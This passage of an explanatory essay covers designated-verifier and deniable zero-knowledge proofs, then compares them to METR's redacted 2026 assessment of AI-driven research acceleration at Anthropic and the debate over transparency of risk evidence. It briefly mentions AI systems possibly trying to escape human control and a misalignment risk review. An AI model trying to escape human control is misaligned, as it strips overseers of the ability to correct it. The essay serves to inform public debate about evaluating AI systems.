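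The company should therefore make sure that the auditor knows its own secret key. It can ask for a proof of this before each session, but an auditor and a rival who each hold half the key could produce that proof together. Jakobsson and colleagues suggest that verifiers give the proof when they register their keys, while they can communicate only with the registrar. Alternatively, verifiers can give their secret keys to the registrar, but then the registrar must be trustworthy.

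The method also fails if everyone considers the auditor too honest to forge anything, because a leaked proof will then convince them. To prevent this, the company can encrypt the proof with the auditor's public key. An honest auditor won't decrypt it for others, who see only what looks like random data. *Efficient Designated Verifier Signatures* (Saeednia, Kremer and Markowitch, 2003) presents a scheme in which others can check a signature only with the named verifier's help.

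### Restoring deniability when proofs use a hash

If the recipient has no registered key, the prover can't rely on zero knowledge alone to keep a proof from being passed on. A hashed proof can be zero-knowledge and still convince others, because its simulator can choose the hash function's outputs, which a real verifier can't do.

Pass's definition of deniability therefore requires a simulator that works without changing the hash function. The simulator may see which inputs the verifier's program hashes, since a verifier can observe this in its own program. Under this definition, a proof sent as a single message is deniable only if the statement is so easy that anyone could decide it without a prover.

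Two messages are enough if the verifier sends the first one:

1. The verifier invents a puzzle to which it knows the solution. For example, it picks 4 and sends 2^4 = 16, with a hashed proof that it knows the exponent.
2. The prover checks that proof. It then sends a hashed proof that either the statement is true or the prover knows the solution to the puzzle.

In effect, the verifier gets a new key for each session and has to prove that it knows the secret. It could therefore have written the second message itself, so showing that message to others proves nothing. Pass designed the verifier's proof so that a simulator can find the secret among the inputs that the verifier hashed, without running the verifier again, so the method still works when a prover talks to many verifiers at once.

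Deniability makes the proof less convenient. The prover has to wait for each verifier's message and can no longer publish one file for everyone. Pass's general construction also makes the messages much longer, although his four-message version is more compact.

The prover also has to trust that the verifier invented the puzzle. If a rival invents it and gives the auditor only the 16 and the accompanying proof, the auditor can't fake a reply, so a genuine reply convinces the rival.

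### What METR saw and its readers did not

AI companies have started to show outside evaluators evidence that they keep from the public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company gives evaluators access to it and has them publish their reasoned conclusions. In October, the company announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had access similar to an employee's.

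METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the work. Staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

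Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

Readers could still examine the published benchmark results, in which the estimated rate of improvement was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4, so "about twice" is a judgement within a wide range. METR also listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

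Readers had to trust METR about what the hidden evidence showed. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, so even an honest and competent evaluator could have misread it.

METR disclosed some information to help readers judge its independence. It took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable.

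### Arguments for and against the redactions

Publishing the details could speed up Anthropic's competitors, and so add to the acceleration that METR was worried about. Anthropic may also be willing to give access only if it can redact. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review, but it removed nothing. The later team had far more access, so it saw far more that the company wanted to keep secret.

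METR was still able to disagree with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The company under review decided alone what to redact, and readers can't tell whether a particular redaction protected a trade secret or avoided embarrassment. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a worrying example. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The public wording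 was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on opaque judgement at all. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to verify. An accountant can keep a client's books confidential because accountants agree on how to read them, but AI evaluators have no such agreement yet, so they need outside critics to see their evidence.

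Cotra's objection seems right for evidence with several plausible interpretations, while Anthropic's reason is most convincing for details of how it trains its models. Giving a second, independent evaluator the same access would partly solve the problem. If both reached the same conclusion separately, readers would have to rely less on METR's judgement, and competitors would still learn nothing.

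### Why this was not a non-transferable proof

METR was in much the same position as the verifier of a non-transferable proof, since it had formed a view but couldn't give readers the grounds for it. However, an agreement with the company stopped METR from sharing the evidence. If METR had published it, readers could have judged it for themselves. With a designated-verifier proof, the auditor can publish everything it has, including its secret key, and still not convince anyone else.

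METR's conclusion also had no soundness error. It rested on interviews and company data, and no calculation limits the chance that these were misleading.

A designated-verifier proof would also have left the redactions necessary, because Anthropic wanted to keep its methods from competitors, who could try out a leaked method without proof that it was genuine.

A company could use such proofs to authenticate the documents it gives an evaluator. The evaluator would know that the documents were real, but a leaked copy wouldn't prove this to anyone else. This would protect the company but harm the public, because if the company later denied having reported a dangerous test result, the evaluator couldn't prove to a court that it had.

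An undeniable signature would be better for oversight, because a court could order the company to confirm or deny it. Until a court did so, the company could refuse to confirm the signature to anyone but the evaluator. The evaluator could still let outsiders help choose the challenge, so the company would have to confirm its signature on the documents in a room where the evaluator can't communicate with anyone else.
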